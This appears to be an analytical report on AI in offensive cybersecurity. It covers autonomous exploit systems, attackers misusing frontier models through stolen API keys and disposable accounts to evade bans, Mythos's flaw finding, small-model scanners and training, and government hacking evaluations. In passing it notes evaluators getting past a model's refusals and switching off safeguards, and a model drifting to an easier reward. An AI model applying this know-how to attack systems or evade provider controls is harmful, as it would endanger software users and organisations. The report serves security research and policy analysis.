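*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's November findings. Investigators found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several frontier models and several local ones. When the makers of popular web applications released security updates, the system worked out what they had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it with no human involved, so its victims were people who hadn't yet installed the update. The server also held data stolen from victims.

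On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about another automated system, ARTEX, which began as an open-source tool for security testing. Attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google finds that such tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. Defenders also face large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work, so counting exploits is a poor way to estimate the number of successful attacks. The number of zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but this alone doesn't show how many involved AI.

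### How much AI helps people of different skill

The attackers in Anthropic's cases were not beginners. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist had built a custom scanning tool, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. AI seems to have let a few people do work that once took a larger team. That is serious, but it is a weaker claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

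Guru and colleagues found that, across the 832 accounts, an attacker's assessed technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. A beginner's account could therefore score nearly as high as an expert's. But the score measures how worrying the activity looked, not whether the attack succeeded, and the study has no comparison with what the same people would have done without Claude.

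*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study that made that comparison by giving AI to some of its 40 paid participants and withholding it from the others. The researchers paired participants mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a system's weaknesses, then randomly assigned one of each pair to work with AI. Their only AI assistant was Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of Claude. The other participants could not use any language model. The researchers removed duplicate findings and weighted the rest by severity, with one point for a harmless piece of security information and five for substantial unauthorised access.

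Working alone, the AI agent failed to gain a foothold on any of the internal machines. In Anthropic's cases, AI worked autonomously for long stretches, but those attackers used Claude models and had often built elaborate systems around them. One agent's failure with one model doesn't establish what a better-equipped attacker could automate.

A trial this small can also miss real effects. With 20 people in each group, and ignoring the benefit of matching, it has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the groups differ by at least about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Splitting the groups into beginners and experts leaves even fewer people to compare, so the design is better suited to testing whether AI helps at all than whether it helps beginners most.

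*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studies people using AI in an in-person "capture the flag" contest, where competitors break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. The researchers also tested four autonomous agent systems with three Claude models. Comparing people who have AI with agents working alone measures how much the person contributes. It doesn't measure uplift, which is the improvement a person gets from using AI. Contestants are also given a target and told immediately when they succeed, advantages a real intruder doesn't have.

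### Why attackers keep using general models

A break-in involves many different jobs, which gives attackers a practical reason to prefer general models. The Russian group used Claude to research targets, run phishing, write malware and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A specialist model like Avery's would have helped only with writing the malware. General models also come with good tools, such as Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused.

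Attackers can also use frontier models for free. They search public code, apps and websites for API keys that companies have left exposed, or steal keys during a break-in. Anthropic points out that a stolen key can be resold, that the victim pays for the attacker's computing, and that the activity looks like the victim's own. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters used a single victim's key for about three weeks. An attacker who can use a frontier model for free on someone else's account has little reason to spend $1,500 and three months on a small one.

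Account bans have so far changed how attackers get access more than which models they use. In May, Google described automated systems that register new accounts, exploit free trials and switch to another account when one is blocked. Its September report described an intruder who entered a victim's cloud account, turned on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to keep running models there, according to SecurityBrief. In another case from that report, recounted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, too fast for a ban the next morning to stop it.

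There are some signs that attackers are spreading their work across models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. The local models connected to exploit_agent would have given its operator a fallback if a company cancelled the keys. Google's findings, as Markovic reports them, don't show what the local models did or whether anyone had trained them for hacking.

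Stricter controls may be working on the strongest systems. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable or Mythos models, though it could have missed some. It says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed to reach it. Other attackers did great damage with Anthropic's less capable models, so they may have had little need for the best one.

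All this evidence is biased towards general models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can see how people use their systems. Someone who runs a small model at home has no account for them to ban. Investigators would see only the malware. Even when Google was confident that a model had helped to write the zero-day exploit, it didn't name the model. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that the operator had left exposed. The absence of small specialist hacking models from these reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them.

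If the companies managed to cut off stolen keys and disposable accounts, attackers would have more reason to train their own models. Disguising malware would be among the easiest tasks to move to those models, since Avery has shown that a small model can learn it from an automatic check. Finding a way through an unfamiliar network would be harder to move, because each network is different and a wrong step may alert the defenders.

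## Whether small models can find the software flaws that Claude Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners. Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, including some that experts had missed for decades. Within two days a security company replied that small models anyone can download could spot some of the same flaws. If those models could also do the rest of what Mythos did, restricting access to it would have done little to keep those abilities from attackers.

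### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. Another, in the FreeBSD operating system, gave full control of a server to someone without a login. The paper also counts thousands of further flaws rated high or critical in severity, mostly by the model itself. Human reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of them. Developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at the time, so Anthropic withheld most of the details and outsiders could not check them.

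Earlier Claude models could find flaws but rarely turn them into attacks. In several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to write exploits, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

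Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that outside researchers could use only public models. They could test whether those models matched the published findings, but could not test Mythos itself.

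Mythos also had help with the search. Anthropic's researchers had the model score each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then set separate copies to work on the most promising files. Each copy could run the program to test for suspected flaws, and another copy reviewed the resulting report. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Most of the published flaws were memory errors, which a standard tool can detect when an input triggers them, so the model had a reliable automatic check.

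### Spotting a flaw in a single function

The first detailed reply came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, divides the work into five stages: scanning a codebase for places worth examining, spotting flaws in a given piece of code, checking whether they are real and serious, fixing them, and building an attack. Fort argues that Anthropic's announcement blended these stages, and that small models are already good enough for much of the spotting.

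To test this, Fort gave eight models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, with an explanation of what the code does and which of its data comes from the network. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. But this flaw is fairly easy to see once someone points to the function. The OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning to find, and the same models' answers ranged from a nearly complete analysis to a confident statement that the code was secure.

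A critic then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort reran seven of the models on both versions, in most cases three times each. They found the flaw in the original code every time, but most also reported one in the repaired code, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that correctly called the repaired FreeBSD code safe |
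|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1B | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Not given | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37B | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not given | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6B | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Not given | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

Performance doesn't track model size in either set of results, which supports Fort's view that ability at this work is "jagged". But three runs per model are too few to rank the models confidently. Fort also says the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do in an unaided scan, because the prompts gave them the right function and sometimes a hint about what to consider.

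### Searching a whole file

Mythos had to find the right function for itself. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave other models a task closer to this in *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026). It tested three flagship models and two that it describes as open-source. None of the five is tiny. Each model had eight tries at finding each flaw when given the whole file, and eight more when given only the relevant function. The table shows how many of the eight runs produced a main finding that was at least partly right.

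| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

No model reliably found either flaw when given a whole file, and nearly all did much better when given only the function. But "partly right" is a generous standard. Semgrep divided the OpenBSD flaw into three parts, and the models named all three in only 4 of the 40 single-function runs. In one of those four, DeepSeek R1 then concluded that the code was safe.

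Semgrep concludes that none of the models could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That conclusion seems fair for the OpenBSD flaw but too strong for the FreeBSD one, which the three flagship models recognised in all 24 of their single-function runs. Eight tries are also few, since a model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each try would miss it in all eight about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 1,000 OpenBSD runs looked at the file in question, so we can't tell how much of Mythos's advantage came from trying more often.

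A later experiment gave the models more help and got similar results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. For each flaw, the models got the right file, tools for searching it and three attempts. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Early in the search, the models usually settled on other suspicious code in the same file. The Claude result is weak evidence about recent models, because the paper calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists the version identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025.

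### False alarms across a whole codebase

AISLE's and Semgrep's results can both be right, because a model that recognises every flaw put in front of it may still be a poor searcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a codebase has 100,000 functions and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A detector flags all 10, so its sensitivity is perfect, but it also flags 20% of the harmless functions. The number of false alarms is

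0.2 × 99,990 ≈ 19,998

Someone using the detector gets 20,008 alarms, of which 10 are real, or about 1 in 2,000. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 20 months of full-time work. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of harmless functions, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and one person could check everything in less than three days.

In a test like AISLE's first one, which used only flawed code, this detector would score 100%. If it were instead given a file with one flawed function and 49 harmless ones and asked for the main flaw, as in Semgrep's test, it would flag the right function and about ten others. If it couldn't rank them, it would name the right one only about 10% of the time. The same detector scores lower because only the second test penalises false alarms. Real models also fail on whole files for other reasons, such as missing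 the flawed function altogether.

The repaired FreeBSD function somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it is harder to tell apart from the flawed version than ordinary harmless code is. An attacker can also tolerate more false alarms than a defender, because the defender wants to fix all 10 flaws and the attacker needs only one. An attacker who checked the alarms in random order would reach a real flaw after about 1,800 on average. Checking that many by hand would still take 300 hours, but it could be practical for a computer that checks each alarm automatically.

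AISLE and Semgrep both sell systems that surround a model with other software, and both conclude that such systems matter a lot. Fort writes that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", and Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out promising code before a model reads it. Neither company would gain from telling customers that they only need access to a better model. Anthropic benefits if Mythos looks exceptional. These commercial interests don't make the tests wrong, and AISLE and Semgrep both published their detailed results.

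AISLE also advertises that its system found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. This is good evidence that its product works, but not that small models can find such flaws, because the company uses a range of models and doesn't say that small ones found these.

### Small models inside larger search systems

AISLE's next test did use small models to search a whole codebase. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which a cheap model reads every file, writes a short briefing on it, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. GPT-OSS-20b, run on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, found it in two of three runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in all three. Without the scanner, it had failed on the repaired function every time, so the added context and checking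 seem to have helped a lot. Fort does not report finding the harder OpenBSD flaw this way.

Fort then used OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, to scan about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. With help from coding assistants, Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort published. Model fees for all the scans and tests came to less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were false alarms.

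In an independent rerun, *System Over Model, Tested*, the researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics card. The scanner reported 157 suspected flaws and kept 30 after its own checks. After reading all 30, clearbluejar found only one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos had found. Gemma had rejected the Mythos flaw by citing a safety check that wasn't in the code, but it detected the flaw in all 17 reruns on the same file. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an outsider could reach the suspect code, cut the 30 findings to 5. The Mythos flaw, tested separately, passed this stage all five times.

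The largest search of this kind relied even less on its small model. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 4,000 open-source projects using three desktop machines and a model of about 4 billion parameters. Conventional software first picked out suspicious functions, often by looking for places where developers had fixed one piece of code but missed a similar one. The model only ranked these functions for review. Stronger models and people then checked the most promising ones and confirmed 187 memory errors.

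By itself, the small model was a weak detector. When given a flawed function and an unrelated harmless one, it scored the flawed one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 56% when the harmless function was a repaired version of the flawed one. On 75 flaws that were already public, the system ranked the flawed function among its project's top 25 in 16 cases, compared with about 11 if the same lists had been shuffled. In most of the other cases, the model never scored the flawed function because the conventional software had not flagged it or had cut it from the list.

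De Wachter and colleagues believe the design of the search matters more than the size of the model, but acknowledge they did not test this. They also didn't record what the checking cost. Their search found nothing in the mature, heavily tested software it covered, such as cryptography libraries. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested programs. A cheap search may therefore find many flaws in neglected software but miss the ones that made Mythos famous.

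None of these researchers trained a small model specifically to find flaws, but Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) had done so in *VulnLLM-R* four months before Mythos appeared. They started from a 7B version of Qwen 2.5, as Avery did for malware, and trained it on the reasoning of two larger open models, keeping only the examples that reached the right verdict. The trained model beat those two models, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at judging whether a piece of code was flawed. It found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects when run inside a system that fetched related code for it. Many of its false alarms occurred because its input included too little of the surrounding program.

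Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it made the model worse. The model earned the highest reward for detecting a flaw and naming its exact type, which was difficult, and it increasingly called code harmless instead, which was easier. Whether a program crashes is a much clearer signal than whether a written verdict matches a label, so reinforcement learning with a clearer signal might still work.

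Larger open-weight models have come closer to Mythos. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a structured search system that reproduced frontier findings and discovered new flaws using publicly sold Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes another system, which used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw that Mythos had found in the security library wolfSSL. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. That price is for one successful search for a flaw already known to exist, so it shouldn't be compared with the $20,000 Anthropic spent looking for unknown ones.

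*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of recent models. It tested seven models on 12 core components of Windows, without giving them the source code or hints about where to look. Each model could write the same amount of text. An automated judge reran every reported crash and removed duplicates.

| Model | Distinct flaws found | Share of reports that were valid and new | Model cost per flaw |
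|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 60% | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 50% | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna (low-cost) | 4 | 57% | $23 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was by far the cheapest per flaw, which fits Fort's argument that many cheap searches can make up for a less capable model. But letting it work longer didn't help much. In the last third of the budget, DeepSeek found only 2 more flaws, while GPT-6 Sol found 43. Kim and colleagues did not test any model small enough to run on a laptop, and such a model would probably have found fewer flaws than these.

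### From a suspected flaw to an attack

To show that a suspected flaw is real, someone usually has to build an input that triggers it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested this step with models of 4 to 35 billion parameters, all running on one graphics card. They gave each model the source code and a written description of a known flaw, and asked for an input that would crash the program but not its repaired version. Each model had three attempts at each of ten flaws. The 4B model succeeded in 14 of its 30 attempts and the newest 27B model in 21.

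In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failed ones, the model named the right function. The models differed in whether they could turn a correct explanation into a working input. A small model can therefore do some of its own checking without a person reading every report, at least when the suspicion is correct and well described. The smallest models still failed on the harder flaws.

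A crash is usually much easier to produce than an attack that takes control of a machine. When Fort asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they gave plausible plans, but none of the plans included the method Mythos had used to get around the main practical obstacle. Nobody tested the plans, so they may not work. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times, more than any other model tested. None of the small models that AISLE tried has a comparable record of building working attacks.

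## Downloadable and frontier models in government hacking tests

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how well AI models can hack. It gives the same tasks to closed models and to the best open-weight ones, so its results indicate how long companies control a frontier hacking ability before anyone can download a model with similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the delay at 4 to 7 months.

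### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking cryptography. The July comparison used 70 of them at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Of the rest, 25 are for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

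The cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills in one long attack on a simulated network. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering among the tasks involved. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the July comparison, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

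### How far the open models trailed

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. At all four levels of the narrow tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

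The lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been one of the best hacking models even when new. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long project.

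The gap in ability between downloadable and frontier models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that the July result doesn't predict whether downloadable models will repeat those jumps.

The ranges are also easier than a well-defended network. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no security software to get past, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Open and closed models both benefit, so this probably matters less for measuring the lag between them than for judging whether a model that completes a range could attack a real network. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Their safeguards barely interfered with the tests. V4-Pro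 occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI easily got past the refusals.

### What a solved task costs

AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

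The comparison leaves out the tasks on which the open model was unreliable, where failed attempts raise the cost of each success. If V4-Pro solved a task one time in five and each attempt cost $0.28, a success would cost $1.40 on average, which is still cheap. But retrying doesn't help with a task that the model can't do at all, and V4-Pro's $1.19 runs usually stalled early in the attack.

These figures use the prices that developers advertise for running the models on the developers' own servers. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real computing costs may differ. An attacker who wants complete privacy would also need the hardware, and these models are very large. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, as 753 billion parameters, or about 1.5 terabytes. AISI's results therefore show how soon a well-equipped group could have a recent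 frontier ability without supervision, but they are weaker evidence about what someone could do with one graphics card.

### Kimi K3 on the same network

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. The table combines the results from CAISI (2026) with the exact averages from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

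| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model earns credit for each stage from triggering the flaw to running an attacker's code on the target. K3 made progress on some flaws but never reached the last stage.

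K3's most worrying result is not visible in these averages. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 runs that spring, followed by GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July the two most reliable closed models were completing it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in.

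Ten runs are too few to separate K3 from Mythos Preview on this measure. A model with a true completion rate of 30% would still finish at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time. In a long attack, modest differences in reliability at each step also produce large differences in completion rate. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model would need to succeed at 98.9% of steps to finish 7 runs in 10, but only 93.1% to finish 1 in 10. In real runs, the model can often retry a failed step, so it can reach the same completion rate with less reliable attempts.

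CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker gets the public versions, with those safeguards on, so the gap in practice between K3 and those models is narrower than in the table. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. CAISI ran only some of its usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and it based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

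Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in separate tests. K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at staying on track during long attacks and recovering from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing in the same suite. On a harder set, K3 found promising leads but produced no verified solutions.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's low exploit scores. This is plausible because a closed model's refusals limit what a copier can collect. But about three months later, K3's successor did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test.

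### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model was K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, according to Moonshot, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as the training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

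Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take full control. The release version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, and the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

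The 9.5-point drop may be a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be chance. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may contain only 21 tasks, though a multiple of 21 would also fit. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from K3, and most of that rise remained after the removal. On a 21-task test, the uncut version would have solved 12 more tasks than K3, and the released version 10 more.

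This suggests that developers can't easily separate hacking from general programming skill. Writing an exploit requires a precise understanding of what a program does with unexpected input, and a model learns much of the same thing when it learns to repair difficult software. There are other possible explanations. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. A developer who removed the material from the start of training might get a bigger reduction. Moonshot had also put security tasks into the reinforcement learning, so Maier is too generous in writing that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose.

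Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The test is also probably easier than ExploitBench, since K3 took full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's. The 81% therefore shouldn't be compared with the American models' 76.2%. Moonshot says it removed the material so that its open release would not extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

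AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences than its older ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a level no open model had reached before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, four months before K3.1 Pro came out and five months before its weights did. The removal did not keep K3.1 Pro far from the frontier. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, however, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. AISI concludes that open models' lag has broadly held, while the hacking ability that anyone can download has risen.

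Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for roughly two weeks because of the hacking risk. The delay gives defenders a little time to prepare but doesn't change what is eventually released.

### Small models trained for hacking

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the model Avery trained to write malware. University researchers have tested much smaller models on single hacking tasks, and on some of these a specialist model performs nearly as well as frontier models.

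Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4B model for privilege escalation on Linux, in which an intruder with an ordinary user's account tries to gain an administrator's full control. A computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, so the model could learn first from a larger open model's successful attempts and then from its own. They ran the model ten times on each of 12 scenarios whose details it had not seen, with a limit of 20 rounds of action per run.

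| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| The 4B model before training | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| The 4B model after training | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model | 80.8% | About $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

The training closed 89% of the gap to Claude. With a limit of five rounds, the small model scored 78.3% and Claude 66.7%. In an earlier study, a professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75% of the scenarios, spending roughly five minutes on each. Computing for the final model's training cost about $121, excluding the researchers' time and the other versions they tried. At Claude's prices, someone using the small model instead would recover that sum after about 700 successes.

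The specialist did worse than its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model that anyone could already download or rent and that cost about half a cent per success. The specialist's main advantage is that it takes up 8 gigabytes instead of the teacher's 160, so it can run privately on one consumer graphics card.

The small model's ability was also narrow, even within its own task. Normann and colleagues had left one family of weaknesses out of the training. In the scenario that used it, the small model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while the untrained Gemma model succeeded in all 10. The small model recognised the weakness each time but usually couldn't finish exploiting it. It no longer failed in any other scenario, so this one accounts for its entire remaining gap to Claude.

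Finding a weakness seems to be the hard part for small models. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, cite earlier work in which small open models solved only 8 to 16% of privilege escalation tasks. They improved the software around the models without training them, and a 70B model reached 83%. The local models were held back mainly by difficulty discovering the weakness rather than exploiting it. García-Carrasco and colleagues had described the flaw to their models in advance, which helps explain why even a 4B model did fairly well in their study.

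Gains are smaller on varied and difficult problems. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned a 32B model on 486 successful attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on challenges from three levels of competition.

| Level of competition | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 60 of 91 | 76 of 91 |
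| University | 9 of 192 | 20 of 192 |
| Professional | 2 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

Training more than doubled the number of university and professional challenges the specialist model solved, but it still failed at most of them. It scored 17.5% on the professional set, where GPT-5 had scored 73.5% in an earlier round of government testing by CAISI. DeepSeek R1, which is much larger than the specialist, scored only 16.7%, although the set-ups probably differed. Scores on easy challenges improve with very little training. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's score on the high-school set by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using eight hours on one data-centre chip.

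Newer general models can overtake a specialist of this kind. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that a 35B model from Alibaba, with no extra hacking training, solved 19.7% of the university challenges, nearly twice the 32B specialist's share a year earlier, though again in a different set-up. It also reports that, of two versions other developers had trained further, mainly for coding, one solved 23.4% and the other 4.8%. So more coding training doesn't always improve hacking, at least in a model of this size. Moonshot's results point the other way, perhaps because it trained a far larger model in far more fields.

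The evidence for small models is weakest on long tasks. McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, tested six general models of 24 to 87 billion parameters on a deliberately insecure practice website, in 4,800 runs overall. They passed between 85% and 98.5% of the runs on eight short tasks. But one of the best, a 27B model, failed all 256 attempts to extract data from a database, which takes many steps that depend on one another. Three smaller models, of 3 to 20 billion parameters, did not reach the main test because they couldn't reliably operate the tools.

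McGrath's set-up was deliberately bare and gave the models no way to keep notes, which probably explains some of the failures. The high scores also need careful interpretation, because the models already knew the practice site and, in one of the eight tasks, nearly all the passes came from a shortcut that avoided the intended attack. None of the six models had special training for hacking.

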